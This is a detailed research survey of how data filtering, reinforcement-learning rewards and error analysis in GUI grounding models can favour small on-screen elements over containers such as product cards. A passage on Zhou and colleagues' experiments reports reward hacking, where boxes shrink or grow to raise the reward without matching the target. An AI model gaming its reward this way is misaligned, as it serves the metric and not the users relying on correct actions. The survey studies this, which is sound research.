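After filtering their web pages, Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose one element from each page, giving priority to icons because icons were less common than text. They then had GPT-4o write a description of each target and classify it as "icon" or "text", with no category for a panel or a card. However, they favored icons only when sampling the web data, and did not balance icons and text across the whole training set.

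Zhao and colleagues made their data harder on purpose. They removed examples with oversized clickable regions and examples from sparse screens, which they considered too simple to improve the model further. To grade how complicated a screen is, they define its layout entropy as

*E* = *N*^*w*ₙ × (*w*₁*H*₁ + *w*₂*H*₂),

where *N* is the number of elements and the three *w*s are weights. To find *H*₂, they divide the screen into a grid and work out the share *p*ᵢ of element centres that fall in each cell. *H*₂ is then −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, the usual formula for entropy. It is zero if all the centres are in one cell and rises as they spread out. *H*₁ applies the same formula to the centres' positions along a line, averaged over lines at several angles.

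A screen with four large panels, each centred in its own cell, has an *H*₂ of log 4, or 1.39, compared with 4.16 for a screen with 64 small controls in 64 cells. The number of elements widens the gap. With illustrative weights of 0.5 for *w*ₙ, 0 for *w*₁ and 1 for *w*₂, the first screen scores 2.8 and the second scores 33.

This formula does not include element size. A container adds one centre, as a button does, so annotating the containers on a busy screen would usually raise its score slightly. But a screen can hold 64 separate elements only if most of them are small, so selecting screens with high layout entropy tends to select small targets, even before the rule on oversized regions applies.

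Zhao and colleagues also generated new screens by having language models such as Claude write web pages that imitate professional programs such as VS Code, a code editor. They then extracted elements such as icons and input fields from the pages' code. A second method placed several application windows on one desktop background, so the model had to find its target among distractors. The code behind a generated page also includes its panels and toolbars, so the first method could supply container targets with little extra work.

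The comparison of what improved the model groups cleaning, filtering and new screens into a single data engineering step, so it doesn't show what removing large targets contributed.

The extra attention to small elements may also be justified. Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, argue that automated collection from web code probably overrepresents elements with text and misses small icons. To build their dataset, GroundCUA, they had people annotate almost every visible element on 56,000 desktop screenshots. Its average element covers 0.13% of the screen, compared with 0.53% in OS-Atlas, 2.1% in the phone dataset AMEX and 4.2% in Widget Caption.

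Even GroundCUA's thorough annotation seems to include few large containers. It has 64 elements per screenshot, and their areas add up to about 8% of the screen on average, so a panel that filled half the screen could appear in at most one screenshot in six. A dataset can have few large targets even without a filter, because annotators think of elements as controls or pieces of text.

Training on small targets did not hurt scores in a comparison by Feizi and colleagues. They trained the same 3B model separately on 100,000 examples from each of five datasets, and GroundCUA, whose targets are small, gave the highest average across four benchmarks. The datasets also differ in accuracy, density and subject matter, so the result can't be credited to target size.

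### Gaps on the right of the screen

Data selection can skew the positions of targets as well as their sizes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues plotted the centres of the targets in their training data and found that web datasets had almost no buttons on the right side of the screen. They attribute this to web design, which often puts sidebars on the left and leaves the right for scroll bars. A model could learn from such data that targets are rarely on the right, and this shortcut would fail in desktop programs with controls along that edge.

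As a remedy, they divided the screen into a 50 by 50 grid and limited how many targets could come from each cell. They ranked the cells by number of targets, set the limit to the number at a chosen point in the ranking, and sampled at random from any cell that exceeded it. To test the effect, they trained models on 5 million examples each and replaced part of the public data with their own.

| Training data | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Internal Windows test |
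|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 85.3% | 32.3% | 89.1% |
| 3% screenshots from Bing image search | 85.5% | 32.7% | 89.6% |
| 30% Common Crawl, before resampling | 85.8% | 31.5% | 90.0% |
| 30% Common Crawl, after resampling | 85.5% | 33.1% | 89.6% |
| 30% resampled Common Crawl and 3% Bing | 86.1% | 33.3% | 89.7% |

Resampling raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score by 1.6 points, or about 25 instructions. The other two scores fell slightly, and on the internal test, which has 211 examples, the difference was one answer. This is modest evidence that evening out positions helps on high-resolution professional screens.

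But evening out positions can also change the mix of sizes. For the kettle's card to be fully visible, its centre must be at least 150 pixels from the sides of the screen and 200 from the top and bottom. This limits the centre to 53% of the screen's area, compared with 91% for the "Buy" button. Only small or very narrow elements can be centred in the cells along the edges, so a developer who samples evenly across all the cells will include more of these elements, unless the sampling also takes size into account.

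### Better scores, but no test on containers

There are good reasons to keep most of these filters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that training failed until they cleaned the noise from their web data. Many outer boxes are also useless as targets because they only arrange the page and do nothing when clicked. If users rarely mean such a box, *p* was already low, and removing the box doesn't change the best answer.

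Gelato's results also suggest that filtering doesn't generally reduce accuracy on larger targets. The final model, Gelato-30B-A3B, was trained on Click-100k with reinforcement learning and improved on its base model by 3.4 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, where targets are tiny, and by 6.2 points on OSWorld-G, which includes panels and toolbars. If the filters had seriously weakened the model on larger elements, a smaller gain on OSWorld-G would have been more likely. But OSWorld-G counts any click inside the target's box as correct, so its scores can't show whether the model clicked a child element instead of its container.

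The nine-point gain in the smaller test has a similar limitation. ScreenSpot-Pro's targets are very small, so a filter that shifts the training data towards small elements could raise the score even if it made the model worse at choosing containers.

None of the three teams reports accuracy on container targets before and after filtering. Zhao and colleagues come closest. They report a score on OSWorld-G's layout category, but not for the same model trained on unfiltered data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained some models to return boxes and measured their IoU, which could have revealed a preference for child elements, but they used IoU to compare output formats and compared their data mixes only by clicks.

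## How can reinforcement learning strengthen or weaken the bias?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy annotated answers, so its behavior depends on which examples pass the filters. In reinforcement learning, it learns from comparisons among its own attempts. It can unlearn a preference for small elements only if some attempts choose the container and earn a higher reward than those that choose a child element, which never happens under the usual box-hit reward.

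### GRPO on a single example

Take the instruction "Buy the blue kettle", with the button as the target. The model makes eight attempts, which can differ because its answers are partly random, and each earns 1 for a hit or 0 for a miss. GRPO then takes three steps:

1. Each reward becomes an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
2. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any answer's probability by more than a set fraction in one update.
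3. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities drift away from those of the starting model.

If six of the eight attempts hit the button, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each hit then has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each miss has an advantage of −1.73.

| Hits out of eight | Advantage of each hit | Advantage of each miss | Sum of all eight, ignoring signs |
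|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none | 0 |

The last column roughly measures how much each example changes the model. An example with one hit has as much effect as an example with seven, so GRPO doesn't give difficult examples more weight than easy ones. Groups in which every attempt hits or every attempt misses have no effect.

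### Why the push goes only one way

The instruction "Select the blue kettle" could mean the card or something inside it. Suppose five attempts land at the centre of the card and three land on the "Buy" button. If the annotated target is the card, all eight are hits and the model learns nothing. If the target is the button, the three clicks on it have an advantage of +1.29 and the other five have −0.77.

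Under box-hit scoring, a click on the button counts as correct whether the target is the button or the card that contains it. An ambiguous instruction can therefore push the model towards the button but never back towards the card, even if the card is the right answer nine times out of ten. If a few attempts miss the card altogether, a card example does produce a training signal, but it reinforces clicks on the button and on the card's centre equally.

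This drift is deduced from the formula, and none of the teams discussed below measured it. It also requires ambiguous instructions whose target is the child element. Examples whose instruction says "the card" don't push the model directly towards the button, though a habit learned from vaguer instructions might carry over.

### Filtering by pass rate

Unanimous groups waste computation, so developers try to remove them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had the starting model attempt each candidate example for POINTS-GUI-G eight times, and kept those with a pass rate between 0% and 75%, or at most six hits. They don't make clear whether this included examples with no hits. *GUI-C2* and *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) keep examples with one to seven hits.

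Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, filter during training instead. Their model, GUI-Cursor, moves a cursor towards the target in up to four steps. They sample 12 attempts per instruction and skip the group if all succeed or all fail.

To see how these rules affect large and small targets, suppose the weaker model from the earlier example hits the card on 90% of attempts and the "Buy" button on 40%, and that its attempts are independent.

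| Rule | Card examples kept | Button examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| At most six hits out of eight | 19% | 97% to 99% |
| One to seven hits out of eight | 57% | 98% |
| One to eleven hits out of twelve | 72% | Nearly 100% |

All three rules remove more cards than buttons, especially the 75% limit. But real attempts at the same example tend to be alike, so more groups are unanimous than this calculation implies. Some of those groups involve tiny targets that the model misses every time, so a rule that drops complete failures can remove the smallest targets along with the largest. *GUI-C2* lists the loss of these hard examples as a limitation, and also says that its filter neglects class balance.

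When every attempt at an example misses, *UI-AGILE* (Lian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) crops the screenshot to a smaller area that still contains the target and lets the model try again, with up to four rounds of sampling. It skips this step if the target is too big for the crop. The method therefore keeps small targets in training, but has no equivalent step for large targets that the model always hits.

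Under box-hit rewards, dropping a card that the model always hits makes no difference at first, because the card would have produced no training signal. It could do harm later. If training on small targets made the model worse at hitting cards, card examples would start to produce mixed results, and training on them would correct the decline. GUI-Cursor's filter would include these examples again because it checks each group during training, whereas a filter that runs only once, before training, would already have removed them.

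The KL penalty would normally limit such a decline. However, Zhou and colleagues trained without one, *GUI-C2* sets its weight to zero, and the objective as written by Zhao, Liu and colleagues does not include it. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) kept the penalty in *GUI-G2*, with a weight of 0.04. When training leaves out both the easy examples and the penalty, nothing in the objective preserves the model's behaviour on easy targets.

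No one has tested whether that behaviour actually deteriorates on containers. Small learning rates and short training runs also limit how much the model changes, and practice on small targets may improve its aim on large ones. POINTS-GUI-G improved on average across five benchmarks after reinforcement learning, so any forgetting did not cancel the gains. But if the model began to click the button whenever users meant the card, even GUI-Cursor's filter would not bring the card examples back, because those clicks would still count as hits on the card.

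### Boxes that shrink and boxes that grow

Zhou and colleagues compared how two rewards affect the boxes a model predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on 300 examples each from phones, the web and desktop programs, with eight attempts per example. The first reward, *R*hit, is the box-hit reward applied to the centre of the predicted box, and the second, *R*IoU, is the IoU of the predicted box and the target's box.

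With the hit reward, accuracy on ScreenSpot, the predecessor of ScreenSpot-v2, rose during training, but IoU eventually fell and the boxes became smaller. With the IoU reward, IoU rose, but accuracy fell and the boxes became larger. Zhou and colleagues call both outcomes reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward in a way the designers didn't want.

The hit reward doesn't depend on the box's size. A box half as wide and half as tall as the card, with the same centre, earns the full reward although its IoU is only 0.25. Zhou and colleagues say the boxes shrink because training favours attempts that score hits, and smaller boxes that capture the core of the target tend to score more of them.

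Part of the growth under IoU may come from an asymmetry in the formula. A correctly centred box has an IoU of 0.8² = 0.64 if both sides are 20% too short, but 1 / 1.2² = 0.69 if both are 20% too long. When the size is uncertain, a model therefore scores slightly better by overestimating it.

A box that shrinks is not the same thing as the choice of a smaller element. In the first case the model has found the card but drawn its outline too tightly, and the click at the box's centre hardly moves. In the second, the box fits the button and the click moves to the button. Zhou and colleagues measure size as

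*λ* = (box width + box height) / (image width + image height),

averaged over predictions. This number falls in both cases. Their examples show boxes drawn too tightly around the right target, so the result is better evidence of shrinking than of small-element bias. It does show that a hit reward leaves the model free to return a box of the wrong size.

Their remedy was a third reward,

*R*box = 4 / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + *v*₁ + *v*₂),

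where *u*₁ = 1 / (1 − |error in the left edge| / image width), and the other three terms do the same for the right, top and bottom edges. A perfect box scores 1. The full reward is *R*hit + 0.25 *R*IoU + 0.125 *R*box. Adding the third term improved accuracy and IoU together and brought box sizes closer to the annotated ones. On its own it failed, because the model stopped producing answers in the right format. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it gives too much credit to poor predictions.

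The shop page supports that suspicion. If the target is the card and the model returns the button's box, *R*box is 0.87 out of 1, because the formula compares each error with the whole screen. The full reward is 1.12 for the button's box and 1.375 for the card's. That small gap is still an improvement on the plain hit reward, which scores the two boxes equally.

### Giving small targets more weight

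Zhou and colleagues also argue that GRPO learns too little from difficult examples. Dividing by the standard deviation can shift attention towards very easy or very hard ones, and they wanted to favour the hard ones deliberately. They used size as a stand-in for difficulty and multiplied each example's contribution by

*w* = 0.5 + (1/*λ* − min) / (max − min),

where *λ* is now the relative size of the target's own box, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of 1/*λ* in the data. The weights run from 0.5 for the largest target to 1.5 for the smallest. If the largest target fills the screen and the smallest is an icon 16 pixels square, the card's weight is 0.54, the button's is 0.72 and the icon's is 1.5. The icon then counts almost three times as much as the card.

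| Training objective | Average on ScreenSpot | Desktop | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 82.3% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| With a correction for answer length | 83.2% | 77.8% | 79.1% |
| With weights for target size | 83.3% | 76.0% | 81.4% |

The length correction in the middle row stops GRPO from favouring long wrong answers. Weighting by size raised the average by one point. That gain came entirely from web pages, and accuracy on phone icons fell from 82.4% to 79.6%. This is weak evidence that the weighting helps, and the scores don't separate large targets from small ones.

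The same experiment comes closest to testing for forgetting. Zhou and colleagues trained the weighted model without a KL penalty and tracked its performance on easy examples. It lagged behind standard GRPO at first, then overtook it. So reducing the weight of easy targets did no lasting harm, at least by a measure that counts any hit as correct. Removing them entirely might have a different effect.

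The final model, GUI-G1-3B, combined these changes and omitted written reasoning, which had lowered accuracy. After training on about 17,000 examples, it scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 55.5% and 23.9% for the starting model.

### A reward that peaks at the centre

Tang and colleagues replaced hit-or-miss scoring with a reward that falls off smoothly from the target's centre. They took the idea from a large set of recorded phone use, in which people's taps clustered around the middle of each element in roughly a bell curve. Their model returns a box. If the centre of that box is *d*ₓ pixels to the side of the target's centre and *d*ᵧ pixels above or below it, the point reward is

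*R*point = exp(−½ [(*d*ₓ/*σ*ₓ)² + (*d*ᵧ/*σ*ᵧ)²]),

where *σ*ₓ is half the target's width and *σ*ᵧ is half its height. A large target is therefore more forgiving than a small one. A second term, the coverage reward, places a bell curve over each of the two boxes and measures how far the curves overlap. It is 1 for identical boxes and falls as their centres or sizes diverge. The total is the sum of the two terms, with a maximum of 2.

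For the kettle's card, *σ*ₓ is 150 pixels and *σ*ᵧ is 200. The centre of the "Buy" button is 80 pixels to the right of the card's centre and 160 below it, so the point reward is exp(−0.46) = 0.63. The table's values are based on assumed gaps of 20 pixels above and below the picture.

| Box returned when the card is the target | Point reward | Coverage reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
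| Picture | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.83 |
| Title | 0.92 | 0.43 | 1.35 |
| "Buy" button | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.91 |

So the reward does penalise an off-centre child. The button loses more than half of the total reward, while the picture, which is large and close to the card's centre, loses very little. The button loses reward because of its distance and size, not because it is a different element. A click on a bare patch of the card in the same place would get the same point reward.

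Two other designs reward central clicks without using the size of a predicted box. Lian and colleagues give a reward of 1 + exp(−4*d*²) inside the target and nothing outside, where *d* runs from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge. Zhao, Chen and colleagues give between 1 and 2 inside the target, depending on how central the cursor is, and slightly less than 1 just outside it. The next table shows the rewards that a model would get under all these designs if it couldn't tell whether the user meant the card or the button. Each reward is a share of the maximum, and the figures for GUI-Cursor leave out its penalties for inefficient movements.

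| Reward | Button chosen, card meant | Card chosen, button meant | Probability of the card above which choosing it pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-hit | 1.00 | 0 | Never |
| Full reward of Zhou and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Lian and colleagues | 0.54 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| IoU | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

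Every alternative gives the model some incentive to choose the card, but all except IoU still favor the button. None of them measures whether the two clicks would have the same effect, which is the basis of a different family of rewards.

GRPO changes this because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group's attempts split cleanly between the card and the button, the advantages depend only on how many attempts chose each one, not on the size of the gap between their rewards. In that ideal case, every reward in the table except box-hit pushes the model towards whichever element is the target more often. Real clicks also scatter, which adds to the standard deviation, so small gaps, such as the card's lead over the picture, may have little effect.

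Under such a reward, filters have the same effect as they do in supervised data. Suppose users mean the card 60% of the time and the button otherwise. If a filter keeps 19% of the card examples and 97% of the button examples, cards make up only about 23% of what remains, and training pushes the model towards the button.

The model must also choose the card in some attempts, so that those attempts can be compared with the others. If supervised fine-tuning has left it with a 2% chance of choosing the card on each attempt, only 15% of groups of eight attempts will include at least one that does. A strong bias from supervised fine-tuning could therefore persist through reinforcement learning, even with a well-designed reward.

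Tang and colleagues found a large effect on accuracy in their ablations. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 examples and tested the variants on ScreenSpot-v2.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Point and coverage rewards together | 93.3% |
| Point reward only | 92.1% |
| Coverage reward only | 90.2% |
| Both, but zero outside the target's box | 88.4% |
| Both, with the same *σ* for every target | 87.8% |
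| Box-hit | 87.4% |
| Box-hit plus IoU above 0.5 | 86.5% |
| IoU above 0.5 | 85.8% |

Most of the gain seems to come from giving partial credit for near misses and scaling the reward to the target. Differences of one or two points are less reliable, because Tang and colleagues report two scores, 93.3% and 91.4%, for the same setting (*σ* = half the side length) under different names. Either the description contains an error or repeated runs vary by about two points.

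The scores also can't show whether the reward made the model better at choosing containers, because ScreenSpot-v2 uses box-hit scoring.

### Difficulty scores in GUI-C2

*GUI-C2* weights its examples by a broader measure of difficulty. The starting model makes eight attempts at each example, and the score is

0.40 × misses + 0.20 × distance + 0.15 × short side + 0.10 × area + 0.10 × spread + 0.05 × unreadable answers.

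Each term runs from 0 for easy to 1 for hard. "Distance" is the average distance of the clicks from the target's box, and "spread" is how widely the clicks scatter. The two size terms together make up a quarter of the score. The short side has its own term because a long line of text can have a large area and still be hard to click.

For the kettle's card, both size terms are zero. The "Buy" button scores 0.69 for its short side and 0.80 for its area, which adds 0.18 to its difficulty. Size also affects the score indirectly, since the model misses small targets more often. If the model hits the card seven times and the button three times, the terms for misses and size add up to 0.05 for the card and 0.43 for the button.

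The next step ranks the examples from each platform by difficulty, from *q* = 0 for the easiest to *q* = 1 for the hardest. Each example's weight is 1 + 0.4(*q* − 0.5), with a minimum of 0.9. The weights run from 0.9 to 1.2, so the hardest example counts a third more than the easiest, compared with a threefold range in GUI-G1. The filter, which removes every example with eight hits, probably reduces the share of large targets more than the weights do.

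Removing the weights while keeping the same 4,624 training examples lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 46.4% to 43.7%, a difference of about 43 instructions. This is a surprisingly big effect for such mild weights, and it comes from a benchmark with almost no large targets. No matching comparison exists for a benchmark with containers, so it is unknown whether the weights lower accuracy on large targets.

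In GUI-C2, the model returns a click and a box separately, and the reward weights the click at 0.6, the box's IoU at 0.3 and correct formatting at 0.1. A click anywhere inside the target earns the full click score. A model unsure whether the target is a card or the button inside it could therefore draw its box around the likelier element and still click the button every time, since that click is inside both. The IoU term would teach the model to draw better boxes, but an agent acts on the click.

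### When GRPO brings no gain

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that GRPO and two related methods, PPO and REINFORCE++, did not improve their Phi-Ground models. They give three reasons. Finding an element involves no written reasoning for the model to explore. Extensive supervised training had already left their models little room for improvement. In about 70% of groups, the attempts were all correct or all incorrect.

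The last figure shows how similar a model's attempts can be. Their starting model was 71.8% accurate on the team's own Photoshop test. At that accuracy, eight independent attempts at an example would all agree only about 7% of the time.

*GuirlVG* (2025) reports a second negative result. A simple version of reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a matched comparison, so its developers added a technique for stabilising GRPO. When GRPO changes a model little, the model will probably keep any preference for small elements that it learned from the supervised data.

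Zhang, Xu and colleagues had more success with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of its own answers, one right and one wrong. DPO therefore uses only examples that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

| Further training | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Photoshop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 32.7% | 71.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.8% | 34.2% | 74.8% |
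| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 86.2% | 34.5% | 75.5% |
| DPO | 86.2% | 35.2% | 76.8% |

They attribute the advantage mainly to the selection of examples. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer leave out trivial examples and may reduce the influence of wrong annotations. But if box-hit scoring decides which answers are right, a click on the "Buy" button inside a card counts as right when the target is the card, so it can never be the wrong answer in a pair.

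## How is a bias read out of failed clicks?

Researchers usually look for a model's biases in its failed clicks. They collect the failures, identify the element each click landed on, discard failures the model didn't cause, and compare the rest with what chance would produce. The method chosen at each step can make a small-element bias appear where none exists or hide a real one.

### Finding what each click hit

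Zhang and colleagues ran the largest analysis of this kind for *ConClick*. They gave the same 16,164 instructions to ten grounding models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and collected 161,640 predictions. The instructions came from ScreenSpot-Pro, MMBench-GUI, UI-Vision, OSWorld-G and a held-out part of Click-100k.

Benchmark examples usually have a box only for the target, so OmniParser supplied boxes for the other elements on each screenshot. A wrong click counted as an element error if it landed inside one of OmniParser's boxes, and as a background error otherwise. Two annotators checked the boxes on 100 screenshots. On 87 of the screenshots, false detections made up at most 5% of the elements, but the check did not cover elements that OmniParser had missed. The annotators also reviewed 100 clicks that the procedure had labelled as off-target, and agreed with 92 of the labels.

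The procedure then labels each error as near or far. The near zone is a rectangle around the target, with three times its width and height. For the "Buy" button, the zone measures 300 by 120 pixels, so a click on the kettle's picture is a far error even though the picture is on the same card. For the card itself, the zone is 900 pixels wide and taller than the screen. It covers 47% of the screenshot, so the near and far labels mean little when the target is a container.

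Nested elements cause a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues compared which elements different models chose. When boxes overlapped, they credited the click to the smallest one, and they dropped every box that covered more than 35% of the screenshot. Suppose a card contains a picture and a "Buy" button. The target is the button, but the model wrongly chooses the whole card and clicks its centre, which is on the picture. The procedure records the picture as the model's choice, even though the model's mistake was to choose an element that was too large.

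A researcher who listed the sizes of the elements hit by wrong clicks would therefore find mostly small ones, whatever the model's bias. The list omits the opposite mistake, clicking the "Buy" button when the target is the card, because box-hit scoring counts that click as correct.

Some models write a short explanation before they click, which gives a second clue to which element they chose. If a model writes that it will select the card but then clicks the button, it probably chose the right element and gave the wrong coordinates. In one case from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), which tests grounding models on altered screenshots, the model correctly described where the "Notifications" entry was in a sidebar but gave coordinates somewhere else.

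### Discarding failures that aren't the model's fault

Technical faults are the easiest to remove. In *GUI-Primitives*, Llama-3.2-V returned the point (0, 0) on about 46% of the diagnostic items. Counting those answers as choices would suggest a strong preference for whatever is in the top left corner. *GUI-Primitives* also had to fix an error in which a model's coordinates referred to a shrunken copy of the screenshot.

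Faulty or incomplete labels are harder to detect. *VenusBench-GD* (2025), a multi-platform benchmark, describes a common fault called ambiguous reference, in which an instruction fits several elements but the annotation accepts only one. It also cites an estimate that about 23% of the examples in existing grounding datasets have annotation problems. In *WinDeskGround* (2026), a benchmark of desktops with several open windows, 9.6% of the examples had more than one valid target. The share rose from 4.6% at the easiest level to 15.4% at the hardest.

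In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan and colleagues test such alternatives by carrying out the clicks. They count a click as correct if it has the same outcome as a click on the target, wherever it lands. Their program opens a page in a browser, clicks a point and records what happens: a new page, a new window, a request to change data on the server, a dialog, a visible change to the page, or nothing. It blocks moves to a new page and data-changing requests before they take effect, so every click starts from the same state.

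They first mapped what clicks did across the pages of two applications, the code-hosting site Gitea and the shop Oscar. A target's box and its outcome disagreed if another element did the same thing, if at least a tenth of the box did nothing, or if the clickable area extended past the box. They disagreed for 17.7% of 4,970 working targets on Gitea and 31.2% of 1,224 on Oscar. Most cases were duplicates, such as a commit's hash and its message, which open the same page.

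They then carried out the clicks that three models had predicted.

| Application | Model | Box-hit accuracy | Accuracy by outcome | Rejected clicks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 20.5% |
| Gitea | GTA1-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 19.9% |
| Gitea | Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7% | 81.9% | 17.6% |
| Oscar | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3% | 93.0% | 34.0% |
| Oscar | GTA1-7B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 38.1% |
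| Oscar | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 92.3% | 29.7% |

About one in five rejected clicks on Gitea, and one in three on Oscar, did what the instruction asked. The effect was strongest for 193 Gitea instructions that matched several elements with the same outcome. On these, accuracy was 28.5% to 35.2% by box hit and 90.7% to 100% by outcome.

The instructions followed a template that named the element's text. This might have inflated the result, because two links with the same text fit such an instruction equally well. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each instruction as a task a user might give. Box-hit accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points, but the share of rejected clicks that worked remained high, at 14.3% on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar.

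A click can't be carried out on a plain screenshot, so the ScreenSpot-v2 analysis relied on human judgment. It covered the misses of 11 models (the three above and eight smaller ones). Clicks in almost the same place were merged, and 360 of the resulting cases were judged without knowledge of which models the clicks came from. Two independent reviewers judged 60 of these cases and agreed closely with the original labels.

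| Screenshots | Cases | On the target's control, outside its box | On another control with the same function | Real errors | Undecided | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 145 | 8 | 12 | 119 | 6 | 14.4% |
| Phone | 104 | 1 | 0 | 97 | 6 | 1.0% |
| Desktop | 111 | 0 | 1 | 105 | 5 | 0.9% |
| All | 360 | 9 | 13 | 321 | 17 | 6.4% |

The last column excludes the undecided cases. The 95% confidence interval for the overall share runs from 4.3% to 9.5%. Yuan and colleagues say the platforms differ because developers often build web pages with several routes to one action, while a control in a phone or desktop program usually has a single clickable area.

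The share was also higher for better models. Correct clicks made up 20.6% of cases that included a click by one of the three strong models, compared with 2.9% of cases that involved only the smaller models. As models improve, a larger share of the clicks that such benchmarks count as errors may be correct.

Another review found a lower share of valid alternatives. Zhang and colleagues drew 500 of their element errors at random and gave Gemini 3.5 Flash each screenshot with one box around the target and another around the element the model had clicked. Gemini labeled only the target as matching the instruction in 94% of cases. The other 6% is an upper limit on valid alternatives, since it may include wrong labels or instructions that matched neither box.

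That is close to the 6.4% for ScreenSpot-v2 but far below the shares for the two live applications. The samples probably explain much of the difference, since ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision consist of desktop software, where Yuan and colleagues found almost no valid alternatives. The methods also differ, because Gemini judged whether an element matched the words without seeing what a click on it would do. Yuan and colleagues call the comparison only broad. The two results suggest that, in a study of small-element bias, checking for equivalents matters a great deal on web pages and much less in professional desktop programs.

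### When the box covers only part of a control

In nine of the audited cases, the model clicked the right control but the annotated box was too small. Typically, the box covers only the icon on a button that also contains a word. If the model clicks the word, box-hit scoring counts the click as a miss, and an analysis based on OmniParser's boxes may record that the model chose a neighbouring piece of text. The model actually chose the whole button, which is larger than the annotated target.

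*ScaleCUA* (2025), which describes a large dataset for training computer-use agents, shows one way such boxes arise. In the layout files for phone screens, its developers often found a single clickable box covering several controls with different effects. They therefore prioritised the innermost elements and tightened the boxes around them. Where an icon and a text label were side by side, they favoured the icon, because on some systems only the icon responds to a tap.

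The same procedure keeps an outer element only if its centre is outside the boxes of all its child elements. The kettle's card would fail this test, since its centre is on the picture. A rule like this can therefore remove containers from training data. If developers used it to label a benchmark, it could also make a model look wrong for choosing a whole control.

These labelling rules have a sensible purpose, and the nine cases are only 2.6% of the 343 that the audit could decide. But all nine affect the count in the same direction, because in each one the model chose the larger element and a careless analysis would record that it chose a small distractor.

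### Does crediting equivalent clicks help in training?

If box-hit scoring rejects so many correct clicks, training with a box-hit reward might also teach a model the wrong behavior. Yuan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,589 training instructions from Gitea, 313 of which had at least one equivalent element. They rewarded one group of models only for clicks in the target's box, and another group also for clicks on an equivalent element. They trained each version three times with different random seeds.

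| Reward | Gitea, new page layouts | Oscar | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.4% | 91.0% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Box-hit | 85.2% | 89.6% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| Box-hit plus equivalents | 85.0% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 86.7% |

The first two columns measure accuracy by outcome, and the last two use box-hit scoring. Mind2Web is a collection of real web pages. On every test, the two rewards' averages were within a quarter of a point of each other.

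With one seed, the broader reward came out 1.4 points ahead of the plain reward on ScreenSpot-v2, a statistically significant gain. With another seed, the plain reward was ahead by a similarly significant margin. Either run alone would have been misleading, so a claim that some filter or reward creates a small-element bias would also need repeated training runs.

The broader reward had little left to improve, because all the trained models found a working element every time on the 96 test instructions with exact duplicates, although they picked the annotated copy only 27% to 29% of the time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that on these items the box-hit reward acts as label noise that averages out. It's doubtful that this would apply to nested elements. When two links are identical, there is no consistent reason to annotate one over the other, so the errors can cancel. But if a labelling rule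 always selects the icon over the button, or the child element over the card, the errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel.

### Comparing the errors with chance

Zhang and colleagues found that between 74% and 88% of wrong clicks landed on another element, depending on the dataset. To find out what random clicking would produce, they calculated how much of the screen outside the target elements covered. The median across models was between 23% and 39%. In all 50 combinations of model and dataset, more than half of the wrong clicks landed on another element, whereas less than half would have done so if the clicks were random.

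This is good evidence that the models select a wrong element rather than missing at random. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often they do this. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B was more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.8% vs. 49.7%), yet it clicked a wrong element in a larger share of all its predictions (38.2% vs. 33.0%). More of UI-TARS's misses hit the background.

However, comparing wrong clicks with random points doesn't show whether a model prefers small elements. A random point on the kettle's card has a 48% chance of landing on the picture, 9% on the title and 3% on the "Buy" button, in line with their shares of the card's area. A model that picked one of these three child elements at random would choose each 33% of the time. Suppose 20% of a model's wrong clicks on such cards landed on the button. That is more than six times the 3% expected from random points, but less than the 33%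 expected from picking elements at random. Small elements are numerous, so a test for small-element bias needs a baseline that weights elements equally instead of by area.

Different models also tended to choose the same distractor. In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, two or more of them chose the same one. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much agreement to expect by chance, which can be high. If all ten models miss and each picks at random from 20 equally likely elements, at least two will agree 93% of the time.

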